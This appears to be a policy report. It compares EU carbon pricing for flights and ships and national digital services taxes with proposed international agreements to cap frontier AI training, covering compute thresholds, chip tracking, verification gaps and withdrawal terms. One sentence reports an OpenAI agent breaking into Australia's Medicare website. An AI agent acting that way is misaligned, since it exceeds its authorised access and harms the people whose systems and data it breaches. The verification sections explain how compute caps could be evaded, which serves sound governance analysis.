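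Legislators added a test to the latest exemption, requiring the Commission to assess CORSIA by 1 July 2026 and, if the result was negative, to propose extending the EU ETS to flights leaving the EEA. According to GreenAir News, the Commission had to judge whether CORSIA's ambition and environmental integrity matched the Paris Agreement, and whether participating countries represented more than 70% of international aviation emissions. Euronews (2026) cites an estimate by Aviation Benefits Beyond Borders, an industry campaign, that CORSIA covered about 60%.

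On 17 July the Commission found that CORSIA had not met the criteria. The review came before CORSIA's mandatory phase, which begins in January 2027 and should bring in large countries that had not volunteered, such as China and India. It would be better to schedule a coverage test after a scheme's main obligations begin.

According to Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe* (2026), the Commission proposed to apply the EU ETS from 2029 to flights from the EEA to airports within 5,000 km of Frankfurt, rather than bring back the 2008 rule. A flight from Paris to Dubai would need allowances, but a flight from Paris to New York would not. The Commission would assess CORSIA again in 2032. If it found the scheme effective, the EU ETS would shrink back to flights within the EEA. If not, the Commission could propose to extend the EU ETS further.

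If this becomes law unchanged, flights to Dubai will have gone 17 years without a European carbon price, from 2012 to 2028, and flights to New York at least 21. T&E, which campaigns for the carbon price to cover more flights, calculates in *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights* that 47% of European aviation would still be exempt and that the EU would forgo about €4.2 billion. American Action Forum, a Washington think tank warning of a trade dispute, estimates in *U.S.-EU Aviation Carbon-price Battle Ahead* (2026) that covering all departures from 2032 would cost American airlines alone at least €9 billion a year. The two groups' figures probably rest on very different assumptions about traffic, carbon prices or the period covered.

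ICAO (2026) objected on the day of the proposal, calling CORSIA the only globally harmonised measure for these emissions and warning that the EU would duplicate it. The objection to double payment is weak because the plan would deduct CORSIA costs where both systems apply, according to Linklaters' *EU ETS*. Airlines would still pay more than under CORSIA alone, as Mondaq's *EU ETS Reforms* (2026) points out, but not twice for the same tonne. The political objection is stronger. TTR Weekly's *AAPA statement on emissions trading system* (2026) reports that Asia-Pacific airlines believe a unilateral extension could set a precedent for fragmented climate measures that reach beyond a region's borders.

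Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal. In a note published by the Council of the EU (2026), some member states had already defended the existing division, in which the EU ETS covers flights within the EEA and CORSIA covers the rest, as "a carefully calibrated balance". The 2023 exemption covers emissions only to the end of 2026. But airlines surrender allowances for each year in the following September, so the legislators could again settle the rule for 2027 after the year has begun.

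### Ships: a rule with a review clause

The EU took the opposite approach to shipping. Since January 2024, ships of at least 5,000 gross tonnes have needed allowances for their emissions on voyages between EU ports and for half their emissions on voyages between an EU port and one elsewhere. The EU phased this requirement in, applying it to 40% of these covered emissions in the first year and 100% in 2026. A second law, the FuelEU Maritime Regulation, has applied since January 2025 and limits greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy that ships use. The required reduction rises from 2% at first to 80% in 2050.

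Suppose a container ship burns 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year between Shanghai and Rotterdam. It emits about 31,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and its owner surrenders allowances for half of that. At €75 each, the 15,500 allowances cost about €1.2 million.

The carbon law provides for a review whether or not the IMO adopts a global pricing measure. If the IMO adopts one, the Commission must report on its ambition, environmental integrity and consistency with the EU rule within 18 months and before the measure starts to operate. The Commission may then propose changes. If the IMO has not adopted a comparable measure by 2028, the Commission must consider charging for more than half the emissions on voyages to and from other countries. The fuel regulation also provides for a review if the IMO adopts a global fuel standard.

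Neither clause automatically ends any rule. A weak IMO measure would lead to a report, and European shipowners would keep paying until Parliament and the Council changed the law.

The IMO came close to adopting such a measure. In April 2025 its members approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, which would have set two limits on the emissions intensity of ships' fuel and tightened both each year. A ship that missed only the stricter limit would have paid $100 for each excess tonne, and one that missed both would have paid $380 for each tonne above the looser limit. The money would have gone into a fund for cleaner ships and for developing countries. The framework would have applied to ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85% of global shipping emissions (PortNews, *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027*, 2026).

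IMO members met in October 2025 to adopt the Net-Zero Framework. President Trump had threatened sanctions against countries that voted in favour, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*. Members instead voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. The framework then recovered some support. At the spring 2026 session, 59 countries backed it as a basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. The United States had asked the IMO in March to stop considering it, National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports.

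Technical talks in November produced no agreed text. Several delegations argued that the IMO's treaty on air pollution from ships could not include any mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The main session ended on 4 December 2026 without a deal. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reports that members put off adopting the plan until October 2027.

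The negotiators did approve the outline of a weaker package as a basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. A single limit would replace the two limits, then split into two again at a later date that the text does not give. A company that missed the limit could also invest in projects to reduce shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund, and it could keep the returns, so a shipowner could in effect profit from exceeding the limit.

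Members would have to approve this version in April 2027 and adopt it in October. The rules would enter into force about 16 months later, in early 2029, and Carbon Brief expects that ships will have to comply from 2030. Under the original timetable, the rules would have started in 2028.

Meanwhile, the EU has a working carbon price, and its July 2026 proposal would extend the carbon market to several categories of smaller ships, down to 400 gross tonnes. But the European rule can't replace a global one. A ship carrying iron ore from Brazil to China pays the EU nothing, and developing countries have no international fund to help them pay for cleaner ships.

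The delay also hurts shipowners, who have to order vessels that will sail for decades before they know whether an IMO charge will replace the European one or be added to it. Nine international shipping organisations called for globally applicable rules before the London talks, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026).

### Digital services taxes: clauses for a treaty that never came

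A technology company can earn large sums from users in a country where it has no office and pays little tax on profits. From 2019, France, Italy, Britain and others responded with digital services taxes of 2 or 3% on revenue from activities such as online advertising. Most of the companies that paid were American. The governments described the taxes as temporary, until the OECD could agree on how to divide the right to tax profits.

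Italy and Britain wrote this promise into law differently. Italy's statute contained a *trigger clause*, a provision that changes domestic duties when a stated event occurs. The clause would repeal the tax on the day rules from an international agreement on taxing the digital economy came into force. Britain's Finance Act 2020 only required the Treasury to review the tax before the end of 2025, so Parliament would have had to repeal it separately. Italy's clause gave companies more certainty, but it would apply even if the new rules raised less money than the old tax.

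The OECD's answer was Pillar One, which would have applied to companies with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%. The countries where these companies had customers would have gained the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that margin. For a company with €100 billion in revenue and €30 billion in profit, the first €10 billion of profit would stay outside the scheme, and customers' countries would share the right to tax a quarter of the other €20 billion, or €5 billion.

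In October 2021, 137 countries and territories endorsed the plan and agreed to impose no new digital services taxes until the end of 2023 or until the treaty came into force, whichever was sooner. The United States had announced tariffs on French handbags, cosmetics and other goods from countries with such taxes, but had suspended them during the talks. That month it reached a separate transitional deal on existing taxes with Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain. The five could keep their taxes until Pillar One took effect, and the United States would drop the tariffs.

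In return, companies were to receive a credit for part of the tax they paid in the meantime. Suppose a company paid £50 million in British digital services tax during the interim period but would have owed only £30 million under Pillar One. It could subtract the extra £20 million from its later Pillar One tax in Britain. The countries extended the deal once, to June 2024, and then let it lapse. Pillar One never took effect, so companies had no tax to subtract the credit from.

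The treaty's rules for entering into force help explain the failure. The text the OECD published in October 2023 required ratification by at least 30 countries holding 600 of 999 points. The OECD assigned the points according to where the affected companies had their headquarters. The United States had 486 points, which left the other countries with 513, too few to bring the treaty into force without it. US ratification required a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force or effect in the United States.

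Countries that already had a digital services tax kept collecting it. Britain's raised roughly £800 million in 2024–25. Canada, which had chosen to wait, had a different outcome.

Canada announced a 3% digital services tax in 2020 but delayed it while the OECD talks continued. In July 2023 it refused to support another year's standstill, and in June 2024 it enacted the tax. To make up for the delay, the law covered revenue earned since January 2022 from activities including online marketplaces, advertising, social media and sales of user data (Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Finance announced repeal of digital services tax* (2025)). The first payment, covering several years, was due on 30 June 2025.

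Trump broke off trade talks with Canada on 27 June 2025. Two days later, hours before payment of Canada's digital services tax was due, the government announced that it would not collect it. According to Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025), Canada had enacted the tax to fill a gap while it worked on a multilateral agreement, and would now rescind it in anticipation of a trade deal. Canada therefore withdrew the tax without getting the multilateral agreement that was meant to replace it.

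The Parliament of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) repealed Canada's digital services tax on 26 March 2026, with effect from June 2024, and ordered refunds with interest for companies that had already paid. According to Mondaq's *Legislation to formally repeal the Canadian DST introduced*, these companies had to handle refund paperwork and earned a relatively low return on their money.

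Canada seems to have gained little. The repeal restarted the talks, but the government ended them in August 2026. Western Standard's *Petition calls on Carney government to restore $3.7 billion Google tax* (2026) reports that in October a member of parliament asked Trade Minister Dominic LeBlanc to name one American concession, and he did not. Prime Minister Mark Carney has refused to bring the tax back (Karadeglija, *Carney says he won't backtrack on digital services tax, streamers' CanCon payments*, 2026).

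### Suspending or yielding later

| Case | Clause | What the international body delivered | Gap | Domestic rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, long flights | Enforcement off until a set date, renewed three times | CORSIA, a weaker scheme with about 60% coverage on an industry estimate | Most flights beyond Europe need no EU allowances | Still suspended; partial return proposed for 2029 |
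| EU, ships | Rule applies; Commission reviews it if the IMO acts, or if it has not by 2028 | No adopted measure; weaker outline under discussion | Voyages that avoid EU ports; half of those between the EU and other countries | Working; the Commission proposes to widen it |
| Italy and Britain, digital tax | Tax applies; automatic repeal (Italy) or review (Britain) | A treaty text that never came into force | Companies below the revenue thresholds | International scheme has not displaced it |
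| Canada, digital tax | Delayed, then enacted with effect from 2022 | The same | All the revenue it expected | Repealed and refunded |

Regulators who applied their rule immediately were in a better position when the agreement was late or weak. Without waiting for the vote in London, European officials have gathered two years of emissions reports from ships and set up a system for collecting allowances, and shipowners have built the charge into their prices.

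The usual explanation, that the default matters, accounts for only part of the aviation case. Suspending a rule usually means that its supporters need a majority to restore it, instead of its opponents needing one to remove it. In aviation, however, the default favoured the strict rule. The EU could have restored the duty on long flights by letting an exemption expire, but its legislators intervened every time.

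The main problem seems to have been that the rule had never operated on those flights. Foreign governments would have seen its return as a new charge, and could have repeated their threats of 2012. An expiry date therefore protects a suspended rule only if the legislature is willing to face the original dispute again. European governments became less willing as CORSIA developed, because restoring the full rule would also have meant overriding a scheme they had helped to create.

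EasyJet and Ryanair supported the wider rule in earlier consultations, according to SWP. They fly mainly within Europe, so they pay for most of their emissions, while competitors with many long flights pay for a smaller share. A partial suspension can thus give some companies a reason to support ending it, although these airlines did not succeed.

Suspension had diplomatic benefits. It ended the immediate dispute with China and the United States, and in October 2013, six months after the EU's decision, ICAO's members agreed to develop a global scheme. In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, governments had asked ICAO to deal with these emissions, but it had produced no binding measure since. The EU's law made delay expensive for other countries, and the suspension let them negotiate without seeming to submit to it. No one can know whether they would have agreed if the EU had kept charging them. The suspension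 achieved less after 2016, when the EU had an agreement and kept renewing the exemption without obtaining a stronger one.

Unilateral rules can also provoke retaliation. France and its neighbours faced tariffs until they reached the 2021 deal, and Canada abandoned its tax. The design of Canada's tax probably made matters worse, because a single deadline for several years' revenue gave Washington an obvious moment to apply pressure. But Canada might have given way even if it had started collecting in 2022, because it sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States.

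The scope of a rule affects how much resistance it meets. The 2008 aviation law charged foreign airlines for entire journeys in both directions. The shipping law charges for half of a voyage to or from another country, leaving that country free to price the rest, and has met far less resistance than the aviation law did in 2012. The Commission's new plan for aviation is also narrower than the 2008 law, covering only departures except in a few special cases, such as business jets.

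The three international schemes also failed in different ways, and a clause has to allow for each. The digital tax treaty never came into force, so Italy's trigger never operated. The IMO's measure is late and may come back weaker, and the shipping clause allows for this by requiring an assessment before any change. CORSIA arrived on time but was weak, so the EU then needed a test of its quality. The EU had not included one when it suspended its rule in 2013, and added the two criteria only in 2023.

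### How far these cases bear on safety

All three disputes were about who should pay a charge, who should collect it and who should benefit. Oil producers expected to lose money, as did the United States, home of the largest technology companies. Safety rules also cost money, but they don't usually transfer billions between countries, so governments may find them easier to accept. After the attacks of September 2001, the IMO took only 15 months to adopt a mandatory security code for ships and ports, which took effect in July 2004. The United States had pressed for that code but opposed the charges on flights, ships and technology companies, so the three disputes can't show how long an agreement takes when the United States wants one.

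Delay is also harder to make up for when the rule is a safety duty. A legislature can backdate a tax, as Canada tried to do, and a government that priced too little carbon in one decade can try to make deeper cuts in the next. But testing a dangerous product after it has caused an accident can't prevent that accident. The case against suspending a safety duty is therefore stronger than the record on taxes and emissions suggests.

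Duplication is also a weaker reason to suspend a safety rule than to suspend an emissions charge. An airline that paid in full under both the EU scheme and CORSIA would pay twice for the same tonne of emissions, and the total would rise with every flight. A company that sends one accident report to two authorities spends a few extra hours. Where the duplicated duty is expensive, as with a full inspection, the regulator can keep its own rule in force and credit the company for what it has already done, much as the Commission proposes to deduct CORSIA costs.

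## What an agreement on frontier training would cover

When the EU wrote its carbon rules around ICAO and the IMO, both organisations already had members, staff and a mandate to regulate flights and ships. No such body exists for frontier training, and by late November 2026 no binding agreement limited it. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments had otherwise produced two joint declarations and a dialogue between the United States and China.

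### The declarations and the dialogue

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The appeal is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the leaders did not openly propose slowing AI down.

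A cap on training compute applies before training starts, whereas a capability threshold applies after the developer has trained the model. For example, an institution might convene governments once a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

Four days after the appeal, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The sentences that announce the channel do not define "incident", so each government can apparently decide for itself what to report.

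US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what the guardrails were, when they would start or how they would apply.

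Bessent was more specific about military operations, saying both presidents had agreed that no major one should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement concerns the use of AI and would not restrict what anyone trains. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Most proposals for limiting training depend on tracking those chips, so the two governments would have to cooperate on an issue they now openly dispute.

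The other declaration came from a meeting in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including France, Britain, Japan, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and align how they classify incidents. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use.

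Global News describes the Paris text as non-binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told the broadcaster that he did not object to its contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The US treasury secretary attended the meeting, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to BetaKit. Only five countries signed both the September appeal and the Paris text: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway.

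Signatories to the Paris declaration commit to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A national regulator could therefore adopt another body's standard and still comply with the declaration. But the declaration contains no standard itself, so a statute that accepted "compliance with the Paris declaration" would accept almost anything.

### Four designs for a binding agreement

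Researchers have worked out binding agreements in far more detail than governments have. The researchers' designs differ mainly in what the international body would examine, which could be a country's regulator, its approvals of training runs, individual models or chips.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. Its auditors would check whether a country's oversight of AI met international standards, and the country's own regulator would oversee individual companies. Members could ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The idea comes partly from ICAO's audits of aviation authorities and shares their weakness. If the organisation certified Japan, a regulator in Brazil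 would learn that Japan had a competent authority, but nothing about any particular Japanese model.

Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper on four institutions for frontier AI starts with domestic regulation. National regulators would assess risks and approve large training runs in advance, and data centres would report how their customers used them. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national regimes, as the IAEA does with national accounts of nuclear material. A separate agreement would bar countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regimes.

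This design would give a regulator the strongest basis for relying on another country's approval. If every member applied similar rules under the agency's supervision, Canada could accept a British approval of a training run without first studying British law. However, the pressure to join comes from access to chips, and Trump remarked on 20 November that "China makes chips too", so the pressure would work best on countries that have to import them.

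*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "conditional treaty". Above a compute threshold, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

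A regulator would then receive a judgement about a particular model, which is more useful than a certificate for a country. But the existing network of institutes only compares testing methods, and the British institute has no enforcement powers. So each party would have to pass a law giving its own institute, or a regulator acting on the institute's advice, the power to stop a training run.

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, as a likely cause of human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would work as follows:

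- The coalition prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations.
- Coalition authorities must approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need no approval.
- Governments locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory.
- Nobody may keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
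- Governments restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or defeat the monitoring.

A technical body under an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, coordinates the restrictions and verification. Members can use sanctions and visa bans against countries that refuse to comply, and can disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist, so they include a version that governments could adopt in stages. They also accept that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and creating some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that inspectors might learn sensitive information. They think these drawbacks are justified because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. A government that puts the chance much lower would probably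 prefer one of the other designs.

Under the draft, a country that joined would need a statute that bans large training runs, makes owners declare their chips and gives inspectors access to private buildings. It would also need to restrict some kinds of research, which many constitutions protect as free expression. Developers that already complained about duplicated paperwork would have more regulators to deal with after the agreement, at least where the national authority kept its own duties.

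Smaller countries would have little influence over the rules they enforced. Scher and colleagues want amendments to need the approval of only a few parties, so that the coalition can respond quickly, and the thresholds could change after the agreement takes effect. If a country's statute referred to the agreement "as amended from time to time", the United States and China might therefore change that country's domestic limit by amending the agreement.

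| Design | What a national regulator could rely on | What it would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of jurisdictions (Trager and colleagues) | A finding that another country's regulator meets international standards | Judge individual models; police its own developers; restrict trade with uncertified countries |
| International agency over similar national regimes (Belfield) | Another regulator's approval of a training run, which the agency monitors | Approve runs at home; collect reports from its own data centres |
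| Conditional treaty (Scholefield, Martin and Barten) | An audit of a particular model, and a decision whether to pause it | Enforce a pause; regulate models below the threshold and after release |
| Training caps and chip tracking (Scher and colleagues) | Assurance that nobody has exceeded the cap; approval of smaller runs | Find chips, admit inspectors and enforce the bans on training and research |

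### What different caps would leave to national law

Published proposals to ban the largest training runs set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. The draft by Scher and colleagues would cap training at 10^24 operations, near the low end. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a cap of 10^27, near the high end, along with a limit on the speed at which a finished model may run. The existing legal thresholds of 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in the three American states fall between the two.

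A cluster of 30,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would perform 10^24 operations in about 23 hours. It would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^27, so a developer training at that scale would build a larger cluster.

| Training compute | Cap at 10^24, with approval from 10^22 | Cap at 10^27, with no duties below it | National law in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
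| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval | Allowed | No frontier duties |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval | Allowed | EU basic duties |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | Banned | Allowed | EU basic duties |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | Banned | Allowed | EU systemic-risk duties |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | Banned | Allowed | EU systemic-risk duties and three state laws |
| Above 10^27 | Banned | Banned | EU systemic-risk duties and three state laws |

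Under the lower cap, developers would not train any new models large enough to reach either legal threshold. DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite, so the cap would prohibit another training run of either size. The EU's AI Office could still designate smaller models, but the three states could not cover them without changing their definitions.

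Scher and colleagues would let people continue to use current AI, and CSIS counted about 18 models above 10^25 operations in May 2026. If a legislature repealed its national frontier law when the cap took effect, companies could keep selling the largest existing models without the duties that law imposed.

By contrast, at most three of the models in CSIS's count could have exceeded a cap of 10^27 operations, since only three had exceeded 10^26. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and comply fully with the agreement without anyone examining the model under it. Models between 10^26 and 10^27 would be subject only to national and EU law. If a country accepted compliance with the agreement as compliance with its own law, nobody would examine models in that range there.

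The drafter also has to check that both texts count the same operations. The three states count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, as well as initial training. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10^23 operations on initial training and another 3 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^24 exceeds the lower cap, but a treaty that counted only the initial run would allow the training.

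Any fixed cap also becomes weaker as methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take less than 10^24 in a little over four years, and would fit under the stricter cap. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training.

### Duties that would stay with national authorities

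An agreement on training can take over duties that arise when somebody plans or carries out a training run, such as notifying an authority or obtaining approval. Most duties in frontier laws arise later, such as reporting an incident after a model has hurt someone or protecting a whistleblower. An international inspector does not fulfil these later duties by confirming the size of a training run.

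A cap on new training would not have stopped the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare website, even if the cap had been adopted the day before and perfectly enforced, because OpenAI had already trained the model. Nor would the Australian government have learned of the breach any sooner.

National authorities would therefore need to keep their own incident reporting, whistleblower protection, emergency orders and penalties. A cap on training would not replace these rules either:

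- *Rules on use.* Laws on fraud, medical devices, hiring or chatbots for children apply to what a model does, whatever its size.
- *Security of existing models.* Thieves can copy weights without training anything.
- *Liability.* Somebody has to decide who pays when a model causes damage. The Paris signatories treat this as a task for national legal frameworks, including where harm crosses borders.

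Whether an agreement covers safety testing depends on its design. Under the conditional treaty, auditors would examine the model itself, and a regulator could use their findings. A pure compute cap would require no safety tests, because compliance depends only on the amount of compute used, so a regulator that required tests for biological risk before the agreement would have just as much reason to require them afterwards.

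The agreement might even increase the need for some of these duties. If developers could no longer train larger models, they would have a stronger incentive to make existing ones more capable, for example by giving them better tools or letting them work longer on each task. That could make a model more dangerous without further training.

### What verification can and cannot detect

An inspectorate has to find the chips and then establish what they are doing. Finding them is much easier, because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. A data centre that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide from satellites, and inspectors can count the machines inside a declared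 building.

The remaining uncertainty matters more under a lower cap. Suppose a country has imported 100,000 chips and inspectors find 99,000. If somebody had hidden the missing 1,000 and kept them all running at the rate assumed above, the chips would pass 10^24 operations in 29 days but take about 79 years to reach 10^27. A 1% error in the accounts could therefore hide a serious breach of the lower cap, but would hardly matter under the higher one.

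A violator would need about 320 of these chips to exceed 10^24 operations in a 90-day run, and about 320,000 to exceed 10^27. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost $10 million for the smaller run and $10 billion for the larger. A rich criminal group could afford the smaller cluster and fit it in an ordinary warehouse. A cap of 10^24 operations would therefore restrain AI the most but also be the hardest to verify, and a country that relied on it would need to trust a far more intrusive inspectorate.

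The limit of 16 chips outside monitored facilities reflects this. At the same rate, 16 chips would need almost five years to reach 10^24 operations, but they would pass 10^22, the level at which a developer needs approval, in 18 days. An inspectorate that enforced only the chip limit would miss many runs that the agreement requires developers to declare.

It is harder to establish what a known chip is doing. A data centre that trains a new model and one that answers customers' questions can use the same chips and similar amounts of electricity. Reinforcement learning makes them even harder to tell apart, because the model produces many answers during training, much as it does for customers. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. They hope engineers will later develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips to do some of the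 monitoring.

Yonadav Shavit described one such method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. The chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model's weights while it is working.
2. The developer gives the inspector a full account of each training run, with its data and settings.
3. The inspector repeats short pieces of the run and checks that the results match the fingerprints.
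4. A fingerprint that matches no declared run suggests that the developer has concealed one.

The method depends on chips with a recording function that the owner can't switch off and records that the owner can't falsify. It also requires developers to let someone, perhaps acting for a rival government, handle their weights and data.

| Question for an inspectorate | Current prospects |
|---|---|
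| Where are the largest data centres? | Good, from satellite images, power use and sales records |
| How many chips are in a declared building? | Good, with access |
| Has somebody hidden a few hundred chips? | Poor without a reliable record of every sale and resale |
| Are known chips training a model or serving customers? | Possible with close access; difficult from outside |
| Has someone spread one run across many small sites? | Difficult, unless inspectors can examine the network traffic or the chips |
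| Is a researcher working on a more efficient method? | Poor; mostly depends on interviews and whistleblowers |
| Is the finished model dangerous? | Compute monitoring cannot answer this |

The last row matters most for deference. If the inspectorate correctly finds that a company used 8 × 10^23 operations, it has established only that the run complied with the agreement. It would be a serious mistake for a national regulator to treat that finding as evidence that the model could not help someone attack a power grid.

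### How an agreement would end

An agreement to limit training would not necessarily be permanent, since its supporters mostly want it to end once AI is safe to develop. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missiles, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None sets criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Their exit terms are mainly for countries that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Some treaties contain dates, but these do not depend on whether the danger has passed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, was to run until at least the end of 1936.

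Members could raise the limit in steps rather than end it all at once. Finke calls a requirement for raising it a relaxation condition. A good condition should capture whether the risk has fallen, leave governments enough sovereignty, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. He ranks these qualities in that order, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

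No simple condition has all four qualities. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the limit to end could spend the last year preparing a huge training run. A council of experts could assess the actual risk, but governments might disagree with it. One country might worry mainly about unemployment and another about losing control of AI, and neither would want to leave the decision to the council. Companies would also try to satisfy the wording of any condition, whether or not doing so made AI safer.

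Finke recommends a fixed initial period. Members would set up a new organisation at the start, and it would specify the conditions for safe development by the end. Countries could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. This postpones the hardest question but makes the organisation responsible for answering it. The disadvantage for a national drafter is that the domestic law would pass before anyone knew what would eventually loosen the limit.

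A clear withdrawal clause would probably cause less trouble than having none, because countries might still be able to leave without one, and members could dispute each of the grounds for leaving. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause if every party consents, if the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It might also argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed, which Finke thinks could happen if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had.

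Finke proposes four months' notice of withdrawal. He considers a country outside the agreement that was once well behind, but now has enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members need to be able to leave before that data centre is ready. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but one company has completed a frontier data centre in around four. Most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study require longer notice, with four months falling at the 28th percentile. Finke adds that the figure would change if construction became faster, or if members could reliably monitor or prevent the growth of computing power elsewhere.

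The same construction time could help a country that wanted to leave the agreement. It could give notice, build for four months and start an unlimited training run on the day its obligations ended. The other members would know in advance only if their inspectors kept full access until then. They might have few ways to stop it if, as Finke assumes, no member can switch off another's chips and the main consequence of a violation is a damaged reputation. A treaty could require longer notice, but a government that felt threatened might ignore the requirement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the United Nations still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

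Four months is also a short time for a national legislature to act, since it may be out of session. Even a regulator that can act alone may need to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. If a regulator gave developers six months to return to domestic rules, starting when a leading member announced its departure, it would still be relying on the agreement two months after that member had left.

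## Whether national AI rules can safely rely on such an agreement

If a leading member can leave an agreement in four months, a country that gave up its own frontier law for the agreement could end up with neither. Governments could wait for an agreement before writing rules, write the rules first, rely on outside assurances while keeping some powers, or refuse to rely on anyone. Each option has defenders, but most were arguing about a British bill or about whether Congress should displace American state laws. The American comparison is loose, because Congress can force states to obey its laws, while no international body can do that to a country that refuses.

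### Waiting for the agreement

If Britain alone capped the size of training runs, a developer could train the same model in Texas, and British users could still reach it over the internet. Britain would lose the data centre and still be exposed to the model's risks. If ten countries each set their own limits, developers would face conflicting duties, and each government would later have to rewrite its law to fit a treaty.

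Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that the United States could gain only about six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a US–China agreement without global enforcement would fail in much the same way, probably within a couple of years. A country with no leading developer would gain no time by pausing alone. Fist, Khan and colleagues address this worry in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, where they say that no policy should systematically disadvantage the more cautious laboratories and countries.

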